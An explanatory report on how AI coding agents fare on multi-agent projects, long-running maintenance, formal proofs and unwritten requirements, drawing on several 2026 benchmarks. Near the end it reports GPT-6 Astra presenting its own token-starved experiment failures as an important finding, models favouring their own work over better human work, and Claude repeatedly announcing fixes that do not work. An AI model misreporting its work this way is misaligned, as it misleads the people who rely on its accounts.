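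### When one agent divides the work

Coding products usually have a main agent that starts subagents, gives each a part of the project and assembles the results. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) tested this arrangement in OpenAI's Codex on 30 random tasks from ProgramBench and 30 from NL2Repo-Bench, all of which require building a whole program or library. A single agent running GPT-5.6 Sol passed 76.2% of ProgramBench's hidden tests on average. With subagents, the average was 77.4%, but the average cost rose from $5.69 to $18.32. Both set-ups took about 40 minutes on ProgramBench, but on NL2Repo-Bench subagents cut the average run from 27 minutes to 19.

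The table compares the four experiments. The last two columns give the percentage of tasks completed or tests passed, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Experiment | Model | Measure | One agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khatua and colleagues | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | tasks | about 50 | 25 |
| Chacón Sartori, full descriptions | Claude Sonnet 4 | tests | 88.6 | 58.2 |
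| Chacón Sartori, names and arguments only | Claude Sonnet 4 | tests | 55.8 | 24.6 |
| Mediratta and colleagues, complementary | Claude Opus 4.8 | tasks | 86 | 57 |
| Mediratta and colleagues, contradictory | Claude Opus 4.8 | tasks | 62 | 16 |
| Lyu and colleagues, ProgramBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | tests | 76.2 | 77.4 |
| Lyu and colleagues, ProgramBench | GPT-6.1 Sol | tests | 79.5 | 84.2 |

Agents did worse as a group when each knew only its own part, and slightly better when one of them had the whole specification. The last two rows also have the newest models, but Mediratta and colleagues' delegation results show that the arrangement matters even with the same model.

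It isn't clear whether newer models benefit more or less from teamwork. On 16 hard ProgramBench tasks, the average gain from subagents shrank from 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 6.0 with GPT-6 Sol and 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol. Lyu and colleagues think this is because newer single agents check their own work for longer. But on the ten hard tasks in the random sample, the median gain rose over the same three models, from 2.0 to 5.6 to 8.4 points. Two runs of the same set-up on one task differ by about 7 points, so either trend could be mostly noise. No experiment covered here has tested agents that can't see each other's requests on one benchmark across several generations of a model.

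Subagents help partly by adding more checking. On atlas, a tool for managing databases, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped at 47% of the tests when working alone and reached 77% with subagents. A single agent reached 75% when it was also told to explore the original program thoroughly before writing any code.

Subagents also start with an empty memory, which can help. In runs of many hours, Lyu and colleagues cleared a single agent's conversation every three hours and let it continue from the code and its notes. They compared it six times with an agent that kept its old conversation. The cleared agent was ahead over the first hour in all six comparisons, but finished clearly ahead in only one and about level in the other five. This resembles the experiment that could decide between Newman and Cotra. The result favours Cotra, whose claim that long work splits easily requires agents to take over from each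 other using written records. But the experiment covers only three programs, and the agents could always consult the original program if their notes were missing something.

Conway's prediction was also fairly accurate. For delta, a program that displays the differences between files, the single GPT-5.6 Sol agent wrote all 7,728 lines in one file, while the team produced 22 files. The main agent had instructions to give each subagent its own module, so the instructions partly determined this outcome.

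### Interfaces that nobody owns

In an extra test, Lyu and colleagues had agents rebuild Lua, a small programming language. The main agent kept the core and gave each of nine subagents one standard library to write. A version built by a single agent passed 76 tests that the team's version failed. For 69 of those tests, two of the libraries had to read the core's record of which functions were running. No agent had provided a way to do that, because it wasn't part of any agent's task.

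Destefanis and Aste found a clearer case in an eight-step invoice calculation. Teams of two and four agents succeeded in nine runs out of ten. Teams of eight, with one step per agent, failed all ten because of rounding errors. If the tax on each of three items is 0.334, rounding each amount before adding gives 0.99, while rounding only the total gives 1.00. The agent calculating the tax was told to pass it on unrounded, and the agent formatting the invoice was told to round once at the end. In the smaller teams, one agent had both instructions and could see that they belonged together. The teams of eight discussed rounding in every run but still got it wrong. In their other experiments, naming one agent as coordinator did not reliably improve results, though the coordinator got only a title and not the full specification.

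In both cases, somebody needed to be responsible for the interface as well as the parts on either side of it. A single test at the boundary that required those three items to produce a tax of 1.00 would have exposed the rounding mistake. But whoever writes that test has to know that rounding might go wrong there.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents completed a project far larger than any of these experiments. They rewrote a simplified version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is greater than 2, and Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Mathematicians had expected the work in Lean to take years, but according to Anthropic, the agents finished in 11 days and wrote 13 million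 lines, with 29,500 intermediate theorems. They ran on an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1.

People gave the agents little input. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote the one-line statement of the goal and no other mathematics. The researcher Tianyi Peng occasionally set priorities, for example by asking the agents to finish one major theorem soon.

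The first attempts failed. Agents made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. The effort succeeded after a switch to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and others had built. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University lab, describes it as a unified tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. Each entry is a theorem and the simpler theorems its proof relies on. An agent picks an entry that nobody has proved, writes a proof that assumes the simpler theorems, and submits it to Lean. Meanwhile, other agents can prove those simpler theorems, or use the theorem the agent picked before anyone has proved it.

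This is a pure example of Parnas's hidden module, with a theorem's statement as the interface and its proof as the inside. No other part of the work can depend on how an agent proved a theorem, so a 7,000-line proof can replace a short one without changing anything else. The interface is exact because Lean checks each proof against the precise statements it uses. If every theorem in the tree has a proof and none relies on itself, the parts are certain to fit. The agents with the rounding problem had no exact interface, because their functions exchanged numbers and the code didn't record whether a number had already been rounded.

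Even with exact interfaces, the agents wrote some false statements. Other agents usually checked a statement before anyone worked on it, and they caught several false ones. On the last day, one reviewer approved a false statement, but another found a counterexample. Such mistakes wasted time, but because false statements can't be proved, they couldn't lead to a wrong result as long as the top goal was right.

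A goal is harder to state correctly when it takes more than one line. *Prove2Me* (2026), the paper on the platform, cites an audit of machine-written mathematics in which only about 43% of the proved statements faithfully expressed what they were supposed to. Its solution is for people to review the goal, the definitions and the main milestones in advance, and leave the rest to agents. Unlike a team designing a new product, the agents working on Fermat also had a published proof to follow, so mathematicians had already divided up much of the problem for them.

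Some software can have interfaces nearly as exact. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues finished proving that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. seL4 had fewer than 10,000 lines of C, but the proof took about 20 person-years, so few companies have tried the same. Agents that can write millions of lines of Lean in under two weeks may make such proofs practical. Compilers, encryption and file formats are good candidates, and so is the arithmetic in the invoicing program, including the rule that it rounds only once, at the end.

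Other interfaces are harder to specify. Most programming languages can check that a function returns a number, but not that it returns one quickly enough when thousands of customers are using the program. At Scalyr, a seemingly minor change could slow down the whole system without changing any results. The invoicing company also doesn't control both sides of every interface. Even if it proved that its program follows the payment company's documentation exactly, payments would still fail if the payment company's system did something else.

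## Maintaining and extending a system over time

Parts of a program that work together today may not work together next year, after the program changes to meet new rules and requests. An agent that makes fifty such changes in a row has a harder job than fifty agents that each make one change to a clean copy, because each of its changes builds on the earlier ones, including their mistakes.

Suppose the first version of the invoicing program has a yes-or-no field for whether a customer has paid an invoice. This is quick to write, and at first nobody needs more. Over the next two years, developers add reminder letters, a yearly report and a spreadsheet of unpaid invoices, all of which use that field. Then users ask to record part payments. An agent adds a field for the amount paid so far, and every test of the new feature passes. But the code for the reminder letters still uses the old field,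 so a customer who has paid 900 of 1,000 euros gets a letter demanding all 1,000.

### Technical debt and Lehman's laws

In 1992 the programmer Ward Cunningham compared such shortcuts to borrowing money. He wrote that a little debt speeds up development as long as the programmers soon repay it by rewriting the code. Until they do, the interest is the extra work on everything that touches the shortcut. The yes-or-no field may have been a sensible shortcut if it got the product to customers sooner. It later caused a lot of extra work because three other features came to depend on it.

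Meir Lehman and László Belady studied how IBM's OS/360 grew from one release to the next, and in the 1970s they began to formulate what became known as the laws of software evolution. According to two of these laws, a program that people use in the real world must keep changing or it becomes steadily less useful, and as it changes, it becomes more complex unless somebody does extra work to prevent this.

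In 1980 Lehman excluded from these laws any program whose specification completely determines whether it is correct. An agent's copy of gotree is close to this kind, since the original program defines the correct output. The invoicing program is different because customers think of new things it should do as they use it.

Lehman's laws generalise from a limited number of systems, and later evidence is mixed. Lehman expected growth to slow as complexity rose, but Michael Godfrey and Qiang Tu found in 2000 that the Linux kernel's growth had been accelerating for years. Much of its code was in device drivers, which hardly depend on each other, so Linux may show that good modular design can delay the rise in complexity that the second law predicts for a long time.

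### Seven project histories

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), first published as *EvoClaw*, tested agents on the real histories of seven open-source projects. It groups the developers' original changes into 98 milestones, each a coherent piece of work that alters 27 files on average. The agent gets a written specification for each milestone once it has finished the ones that milestone depends on, and it makes all its changes to the same copy of the project. For comparison, Deng and colleagues had agents do each milestone separately, starting from the developers' code.

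Leading agents scored over 80% when they started from the developers' code, but at most 38% (Claude Opus 4.6) when they built on their own work. The drop was largest on scikit-learn, a machine learning library, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93% to 21%. No agent fully completed more than about 13% of the milestones in sequence, and most of those came early.

The score combines recall, the share of tests for the new behaviour that the agent makes pass, with a measure of how much it breaks:

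precision = (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1)

Here *fixed* counts the new tests that now pass and *broken* counts the old tests that now fail. The score is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, so it is low if either is low. An average milestone has 17 new tests and 6,218 old ones. An agent that passes all 17 new tests but breaks 34 of the old ones, about one in 180, has a precision of 35% and a score of 51%. A program can therefore score 38% when nearly everything in it still works, though a maintainer wouldn't accept a change that broke 34 tests.

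As the projects went on, the strongest agents kept adding new features at an almost steady rate, but precision levelled off early for every model because regressions accumulated faster than the agents fixed them. Agents that tested moderately scored higher than both GPT-5.2-Codex, which rarely ran tests, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which ran them excessively.

The newest models in these results (Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro) date from early 2026, so today's best agents would probably score well above 38%. In the same scaffold, the score rose from 26% with Opus 4.5 to 36% with Opus 4.6.

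### The same task from two starting points

SWE-Milestone shows that agents do worse on their own code, but not what about that code causes the problem. The code might be badly organised, or it might contain faults that nobody has fixed. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a benchmark, SWE-Maintain, to separate these two causes.

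The study uses 100 sequences of three changes, taken from 50 Python projects. An agent makes the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' earlier work and once from its own. The task, model and hidden tests are the same both times. Five coding systems, each with two models, produced 1,996 pairs of attempts.

Agents completed the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when working on their own code. The gap was 14.0 points when all tests from earlier tasks also had to pass. The table splits this second result by whether the agent's own code was already failing earlier tests when the new task began.

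| Agent's own starting code | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |
| All pairs | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |

Two-thirds of the starting points already failed earlier tests, and these account for the whole disadvantage. When the agent's earlier work passed its tests, building on it worked as well as building on the developers' code.

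Some of the 14.0 points come from how success is defined. If an agent inherits code that fails a test, it fails the new task unless it repairs the fault, though nobody asked it to and it can't see the hidden tests. Inherited faults also made the new task harder, lowering success on that task alone by 7.6 points. In one project, an agent had to write a function that reads a file comparison from a piece of text. Its code split the text into lines and lost the line endings, so the tests failed. The next task needed similar code, and the agent copied its own mistake. The same agent succeeded on that task when it started from the developers' version.

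Most of the inherited failures were probably not regressions in the strict sense. When the second task began, the agent's code failed earlier tests only if the agent had failed the first task, which it did 57% of the time. In 28% of cases with inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change in the previous step. So agents often built on a feature that was missing or had never worked. A model that completed nearly all its tasks would leave far fewer of these failures.

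In both benchmarks, agents do worse over a sequence of changes mainly because they carry unrepaired faults forward. SWE-Milestone has a much larger gap, partly because its score penalizes broken tests so heavily and partly because its sequences are harder. Its projects average 14 milestones, and the developers' solution to a milestone is about 570 lines long. In SWE-Maintain, the median project has 1,744 lines of code and the median change alters 17 of them, usually in a single file. Its gap on the new task still grew from 4.0 points at the second change to 7.2 at the third. A design has little chance to decay over three small changes, so the SWE-Maintain results don't rule out decay becoming important later.

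One of its own cases resembles the yes-or-no field. An agent had to make a scheduling program work under a newer version of Python, which had removed a function the program used. The developers had restored the missing name once for the whole file. The agent changed only the places the task needed, and its code passed the tests for that task and the next one. Code the developers added later relied on the missing name, and 8 of 10 tests then failed on an unrelated task. Such cases were uncommon. Among the 647 pairs of runs where the agent's code had passed all earlier tests, only the run that started from the developers' code succeeded in 38 pairs, and only the run that started from the agent's own code succeeded in 53.

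### Faults that the existing tests miss

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict this result in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* They removed the contents of some functions from existing projects, had agents rewrite them, and kept only versions that passed all the existing tests. The same model then attempted a further task on its own version and on the developers' version. It succeeded less often on its own version in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 points. The average loss was 4 points for fixing bugs and 8 points for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does).

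The four models were older ones, the best known being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and each did every task only once. Patel and colleagues looked for differences between the agents' code and the developers' code that could explain the failures. The length and complexity of the agents' functions did not explain them. The difference most clearly linked to the failures was in how the code handled errors or invalid input, such as silently returning an empty value where the developers' code would have stopped with an error. When the code differed in this way, the odds that the developers' version was the one to succeed were 1.8 times as high.

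This makes the contradiction smaller than it looks. A function that hides an error behaves differently from the original, but the existing tests didn't check for that difference. Better tests would have caught at least some of these differences before the next task began. Some may have been harmless, since the developers wrote the later tests with their own code's behaviour in mind. But Patel and colleagues could link only about a fifth of the failures they examined to such a change. Most of the rest remain unexplained, and poor design could account for some of them.

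### How agents' designs decay

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy et al., 2026) tests whether agents' designs get worse over time by having agents build 36 programs from scratch and extend each one several times. The specifications describe what a program must do but leave its internal structure to the agent, so each extension builds on the agent's own earlier decisions. One program, for example, searches source code. At first it has to handle only Python files, then also JavaScript and C++, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that writes Python's rules into every part of the first version has to rewrite much of it later.

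No model completed any of the 36 programs without failing a test. GPT-5.5 did best, passing all tests, old and new, at 14.8% of the 196 steps. It passed the tests of the main features at 67% of the steps, so most of its programs did roughly what they should.

Orlanski and colleagues measured decay partly by how much of a program's complexity is concentrated in its most complicated functions, which they call erosion. Each function has a weight of

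paths × √lines

where *paths* is the number of independent routes through the function's code. Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with more than ten paths. Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with 20 paths and ten functions of 16 lines with five paths each. The large function weighs 200 and the ten small ones weigh 20 each, so erosion is 50%.

Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' runs and 53% of the histories of 473 human-written projects. It averaged 68% in the agents' programs and 34% in the human ones. The agents also wrote far more redundant or duplicated code. In one program, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding options to the main function, which grew from 38 lines to 240. Orlanski and colleagues estimate that erosion grew five times as fast for agents as for people. That estimate is less reliable because each of the agents' steps added a feature, while the human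 steps were the gaps between randomly chosen changes.

This is good evidence that agents write untidy code, but untidiness may not have caused their failures. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to avoid a list of bad habits, the average erosion of its code fell from 49% to 21%, well below the human average. Yet it passed all tests at 9.2% of steps, down from 14.8%. GPT-5.4 also wrote tidier code and did slightly worse, while GPT-5.3-Codex did equally well with and without the advice.

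The programs had only three to eight steps, which may have been too few for tidier code to make a difference. The measure also misses some of the mistakes that are hardest to fix later. For example, the invoicing program could be made up of short, simple functions and still store payment as a yes or no.

The cost of each step more than doubled between the start and the end of a run. This may be due to decay, but the programs were also longer by then and the later features may have been harder. Separating these explanations would require adding the same features to a better version of each program, as Pan and colleagues did with the developers' code.

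In October 2026, GPT-5.5 still led the leaderboard for Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, which listed no newer model. Senior SWE-Bench, which requires solutions to be well designed as well as correct, provides some evidence about newer models. Snorkel AI (2026) reported in July that Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each met this standard on 33 tasks, about 35% of the total. All three met it on only 13 of the same tasks. Even these models therefore don't produce good designs dependably, although at least one of them did so on 55 tasks.

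### What better testing could fix

If missed faults are the main problem, a fairly simple remedy is to keep every test ever written and run them all after each change. A company can do this, although the agents in SWE-Maintain could not see the tests from earlier tasks. Pan and colleagues recommend it but did not measure how much of the 14.0-point gap it would close. It should help most with behaviour that once worked, but it would not catch a reminder letter that asks for the wrong amount if nobody ever wrote a test for part payments in letters.

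Progress on Carlini's C compiler slowed to a near halt even with automatic checks to block regressions, which suggests the same might happen to other systems. Good tests can keep a badly designed program working, but they can't make it easier to extend. A company would then notice the decay through rising costs and rejected changes rather than faults reported by customers.

For short sequences of small changes, missed faults look like a larger problem than decaying design. Design could matter more over hundreds of changes, but none of these experiments is long enough to test that. Developers could easily measure this on a real project by counting how many attempts agents need each month for features of similar size. If that number rose even though the agents had access to all earlier tests, decaying design would be the likely cause.

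### Large changes to large systems

An agent can also struggle with a large system that people have maintained well for years. *Lolbench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects 100 major changes to 29 such systems, including the programming language Python and Kubernetes, which manages programs across many servers. The systems average 2.4 million lines of code. To make each change, the agent gets the proposal that the project's community discussed beforehand, which describes in about 5,000 words what the change should do and roughly how. The developers' own versions altered an average of 65 files each.

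Opus 5, which fixes 96% of the single issues in SWE-bench Verified, completed 14% of these changes. That was the best result of 28 combinations of model and scaffold, and half of the combinations completed 2% or fewer. The agents had one attempt at each change and up to six hours.

Most often, an agent found some of the places it had to change but missed others. Depending on the agent, it edited between 37% and 65% of the existing files that the developers had edited. A different solution can touch different files, so not every missing file was necessarily a mistake. But when Peng and colleagues added a list of files and a description of the functions, both taken from the developers' solution, Opus 5's success rate rose from 14% to 34%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from 3% to 25%. Some of the gain may come from learning which function names the tests would call, but the agents also learned where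 to work. A developer who has spent years on the system would already know much of this.

Opus 5 failed two-thirds of the time even with that help, so finding the right places is only part of the difficulty. Its own earlier shortcuts can't explain the failures either, because people wrote all the code it started from. If a company let agents extend a system of this size, the agents would have to find every place that a change affects, in code they had made harder to follow.

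### Rewriting bad code

For systems that last decades, the blog post *Using AI agents in long-lived software projects* argues that good architecture matters more with agents than before, because it lets an agent work on one part without reading the rest. A reader of the post asked why anyone should worry about source code if it is so easy to throw away and recreate. The post accepts this reasoning for programs that people use for a week.

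The low price of running agents supports the case for rewriting programs from scratch. Each step of SlopCodeBench cost about $1.50 with GPT-5.5, so rebuilding one of those programs would cost less than ten dollars. The agent would also know all the requirements from the start, and could plan for six programming languages instead of one. A rewrite can take human teams years, which is one reason they put up with old shortcuts for so long. Agents could also rewrite a single module whenever it became hard to change, which is the kind of work a program needs, under Lehman's second law, to keep its complexity from growing.

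But a rewrite that removes bad design can also add new faults, because every feature that worked has to work again. Only thorough tests or a careful comparison with the old program can show that each one does. A company that has missed many faults in small changes would probably miss more in a complete rewrite. Size is also an obstacle. When the MirrorCode benchmark came out, no model had rebuilt any of its largest programs, even with the original to compare against. The same reader also found that Claude does best when starting from nothing but can get stuck as a program grows, repeatedly announcing a fix that doesn't work.

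Some shortcuts also continue to cause problems after the code is replaced. If the invoicing company replaced its whole program, the new version could store the exact amount of every later payment. But the old invoices would still be recorded only as paid or unpaid, and somebody would have to go through the bank statements to find out how much each customer had paid.

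## Requirements and knowledge that nobody wrote down

Someone who planned that rewrite from the old code alone would have left out the search through the bank statements, because nothing in the program shows that anyone ever paid part of an invoice. A project can fail because its task list omits something like this, even if agents complete every task on the list. Two essays from the 1980s explain why it is hard to list everything a project needs.

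### Brooks on deciding what to build

In "No Silver Bullet" (1986), Fred Brooks divided the difficulties of making software into essential and accidental ones. Essential difficulties come from the problem itself, such as working out what should happen when a customer pays half an invoice and then cancels the order. Accidental difficulties come from the tools available, such as a slow computer or a clumsy programming language. Brooks thought that the major past advances had mostly removed accidental difficulties, and he did not expect any single new tool or method to make programmers ten times as productive within a decade.

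His reasoning was partly arithmetic. If a share *a* of all effort is accidental, a tool that removes every bit of it speeds up the work by a factor of

1 / (1 − a)

If half the effort is accidental, a tool that eliminates it doubles productivity. A tenfold gain is possible only if at least 90% of the effort is accidental, and Brooks doubted that the share was still that high.

Fred Brooks considered deciding exactly what to build the hardest part of making software, because no other mistake damages the finished system as much or is as hard to correct later. Clients usually don't know what they want in enough detail, and he thought it practically impossible to state the requirements correctly before anyone has tried a version of the product. Some requirements also come from outside the project. Developers at an invoicing company, for example, can't deduce which form the tax authority will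 introduce next year.

None of this proves that AI can't do the essential part. An agent that works out how to store part payments is dealing with an essential difficulty, even if it does so badly. Brooks discussed "automatic programming", in which a computer writes a program from a statement of the problem. He agreed with Parnas that people had always used the term for programming in a higher-level language than those available at the time. Prompting a coding agent partly fits that description, since someone still has to decide what to ask for. But unlike a compiler, an agent also makes decisions that the prompt leaves open.

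Agents can even help decide what to build. Brooks advised developers to make quick prototypes and show them to clients. When an agent can build a small repository for about $5, the invoicing company can afford to make five versions of its spreadsheet export and let customers try them all.

### Naur's compiler

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in "Programming as Theory Building" (1985) that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding, not the code. He called this understanding a theory, in a sense he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory of an activity can do it well and can also explain it and answer questions about it. A programmer with a theory of the invoicing program knows which parts of the customers' business it represents and which it ignores. She can explain why the developers built each part as they did. When a customer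 asks for a change, the programmer can see which existing feature it resembles and where it belongs. Naur thought documents could not fully convey this knowledge.

Naur's main example was a compiler. One group had written it, and a second group wanted to extend it to handle a slightly larger language on a different computer. The second group received the annotated code, long written discussions of the design and personal advice from the first group. Even so, several of the second group's most important proposals were patches that would have destroyed the compiler's simplicity. The compiler's structure already offered what was needed, and the documentation discussed this at length. The first group spotted the problems at once and suggested simple solutions. Other programmers eventually took over without the first group's help. About ten years later, Naur found that the original structure was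 still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, and that nobody can recover the theory from documents alone. A coding agent that starts each session with an empty memory is in a worse position than Naur's second group, because it can't ask the first group for advice.

Naur's conclusion is too strong as a general rule, because programmers regularly take over open-source projects from people they have never met. Lyu and colleagues' agents also worked well despite losing their memory, though they could check their work against the original program. The results on Lolbench's large systems fit Naur's account better, because agents missed places that a programmer with a theory of the system should have known to change.

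### Why agents have to guess

A programmer with almost 15 years' experience makes a similar case about coding agents in *Why Software Automation Is Hard*. Developers learn a lot about a project without trying, and remember it when they need it. They may know that three people tried to improve a module, each with terrible results, and that everyone now leaves it alone. They may also know that an odd rule came from a meeting nobody recorded. They know roughly how fast a page has to load, how bad an outage would be and which features the company plans for next year. Few think to put any of this in a prompt.

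An experienced developer can't write down everything she knows. That would take many millions of words, by the essay's estimate, and she would still leave out things she doesn't realise she knows. Written notes also lose some of what she knows about how important, recent or risky each fact is.

Agents therefore have to guess. Developers complain about this, but an agent that asked about every uncertainty would never get anything done. The essay calls this a trade-off with no perfect solution. In principle, an agent should ask whenever

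chance of guessing wrong × cost of a wrong guess > cost of asking

Suppose a question takes five minutes of the developer's time and a wrong guess takes two hours to find and repair. The agent should ask whenever its guess has more than about a 4% chance of being wrong. If the guess concerns how the program stores payments, and a mistake would take two months of work to repair, the agent should ask even when it is 99.9% sure. To apply this rule, the agent needs to know which mistakes would take a long time to repair. Experienced developers know this, but it isn't written in the code.

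Small uncertainties also compound, as errors do over a long job. An agent that has to make 20 independent guesses, each with a 90% chance of being right, gets all of them right only about 12% of the time. New employees have the same problem, but they learn which guesses are safe.

The essay also warns that developers who rely on agents may lose their own theory of the code. A developer can accept a fix because the agent's explanation sounds reasonable, without understanding the problem. If this happens often enough, no one at the company will be able to answer the agent's questions.

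### What could supply the missing knowledge

The same essay also gives reasons why it may be too pessimistic. Agents may get much longer context windows, which would let them consider more text at once. They could then read the code's full history along with the company's messages, documents and records of earlier agents' work. New companies could also write down their decisions from the start, where agents can find them. This idea seems the most practical, since it needs no technical advance. An older company would find it harder because it can't record meetings it has already held.

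Agents might also learn on the job. Newman listed this among the abilities that AI lacked in 2025, but there has been progress since. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Claude Fable 5.2 and two of Google's Gemini 4 models are the first to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game. But a player finds out at the end of each game how well a strategy worked, while a developer may wait years to find out that a design was wrong.

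Faster agents don't shorten that wait. According to the essay, even a company with no human staff would learn what its human customers want only as fast as those customers respond. If they take a month to react to a new version, they will still take a month when agents build it a thousand times faster.

### Agents that ask questions

The most direct way for an agent to get missing requirements is to ask for them. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ICAE-Bench* on 480 projects in 12 programming languages. They started from real open-source programs, wrote a full description of each, and then cut it to a vague request about 4% as long. This hid slightly more than 20 details in an average project. An agent had to build the program from the vague request, but could ask a simulated user up to 16 questions. The simulated user was an AI model that could answer only from a file of the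 hidden details.

Claude Opus 4.8 did best, passing 38.2% of the tests, and GPT-5.5 came second with 37.2%. No model passed every test on more than 13 of the 480 projects. Stronger models have come out since, so today's scores would probably be higher.

Agents failed partly because they didn't ask for everything they needed. GPT-5.5 uncovered 74% of the hidden details and Opus 4.8 uncovered 70%. An experiment on 50 smaller projects gave agents the vague request and every answer the simulated user could have given. Four of the six models still did worse than with the original description, which contained the same requirements in an orderly form. Raising the question limit from 16 to 24 didn't always help either. GLM-5.1 uncovered 71% of the details instead of 64%, but its score fell from 37.4% to 34.4%.

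Examples that the agent could run helped much more. When Peng and colleagues put files of sample inputs and correct outputs in GLM-5.1's workspace, its score rose from 37.4% to 61.8%, although it could have obtained the same examples by asking. Some of the gain may have come from the examples showing exactly how the tests would call the program, which matters more in a benchmark than to a customer. But the result also fits MirrorCode, where agents did well when they could run checks and correct their own mistakes.

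The simulated user was more helpful than many real users because it had an answer ready for every hidden detail. A real customer may never have thought about half-paid invoices, or may answer confidently and change her mind when she sees the result. ICAE-Bench therefore tests whether agents can find and use requirements that somebody already has, not whether they can help a customer work out new ones.

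### Changes that pass the tests but aren't wanted

Most projects also have standards that a request leaves out because the maintainers take them for granted. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measures how often agents fall short of these standards. METR asked four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written pull requests. The agents ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and all but 31 of the pull requests had passed the benchmark's tests.

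The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. For comparison, METR also had them review 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, which shows how much decisions vary between reviewers or from year to year. METR therefore counts 68% as a perfect score. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score is 50%.

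Even after this adjustment, the agents scored about 24 percentage points lower in maintainers' reviews than on the automatic tests, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some broke the project's conventions or were needlessly long. Others had faults the tests missed, such as damaging unrelated code or not properly fixing the problem.

The lower acceptance rate may understate what the agents can do, because they had one attempt, while human contributors usually get comments and revise their work. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems with style and conventions. The changes were small, with human solutions averaging about 17 lines, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier.

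Tests can also fail an agent's solution unfairly. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that open-source contributors often settle a change through long discussions. The problem description, the final code and the tests then don't always match, so a test may accept only one solution when the description allows several. This rarely mattered in METR's sample. The 31 changes that had failed the tests covered 27 problems, and maintainers judged a change acceptable for only one of these problems.

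Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, tried to build maintainers' standards into a benchmark. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how maintainers of 36 well-known open-source projects helped write 150 tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each. They also listed the faults that would make them refuse a change, and a solution with any of these faults scores zero. The requests are short, and the agent has to infer what the maintainer wants from the same context a human contributor would have.

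One task asks for a new function, LOG_WARNING, that prints every warning in a program. When a warning ran over several lines, Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line and printed the rest the old way. The output is identical, so no test of the program's behaviour would fail. But if someone later changes the function to save warnings to a file, only the first line of each long warning will be saved. The maintainer counts this as a reason to reject the change.

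In June 2026, Opus 4.8 led the benchmark with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October, and in November Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best in its comparison. The 13.4% and 49.1% scores aren't comparable because they come from different versions of the benchmark. Outsiders can also do little to check the benchmark, because Cognition keeps the tasks private to stop models from training on them. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a review of an intermediate version, rates it "Not enough info".

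### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

Epoch AI has also tested models on work its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. It grades the results by hand against the requirements it would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% means Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model. The trial grew out of Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, in which the researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his own job. AI failed all of his tasks, though he expected this to change by the end of the decade.

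*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the November results. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 met 82% of the requirements on average and GPT-6.2 Astra met 65%, though they score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. The best result was on a data centre analysis, where two Claude models reached the level Epoch AI would expect of a contractor.

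In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. This preference could be especially harmful in a project run entirely by agents, because an agent reviewing the work would approve what a person would send back.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes in detail some of the mistakes from the previous round, which took place in October and used 11 tasks. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. In another task, for which a human designer made a simple chart, Claude Fable 5.1 made one so crowded that readers would have struggled to understand it, even though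 the model had many examples of Epoch AI's graphics to learn from.

Both of those models scored 65% in October. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's newer model gained 17 points in about a month, while OpenAI's gained none. But a high score may still leave much of the difficult work undone. Hong and colleagues point out that the models may have met mainly the easier requirements, and that a person would still have to find and fix every mistake. A model can become much more useful once its work meets the standard. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart in one try, so Epoch AI dropped that task from the trial and now partly automates it in daily work.

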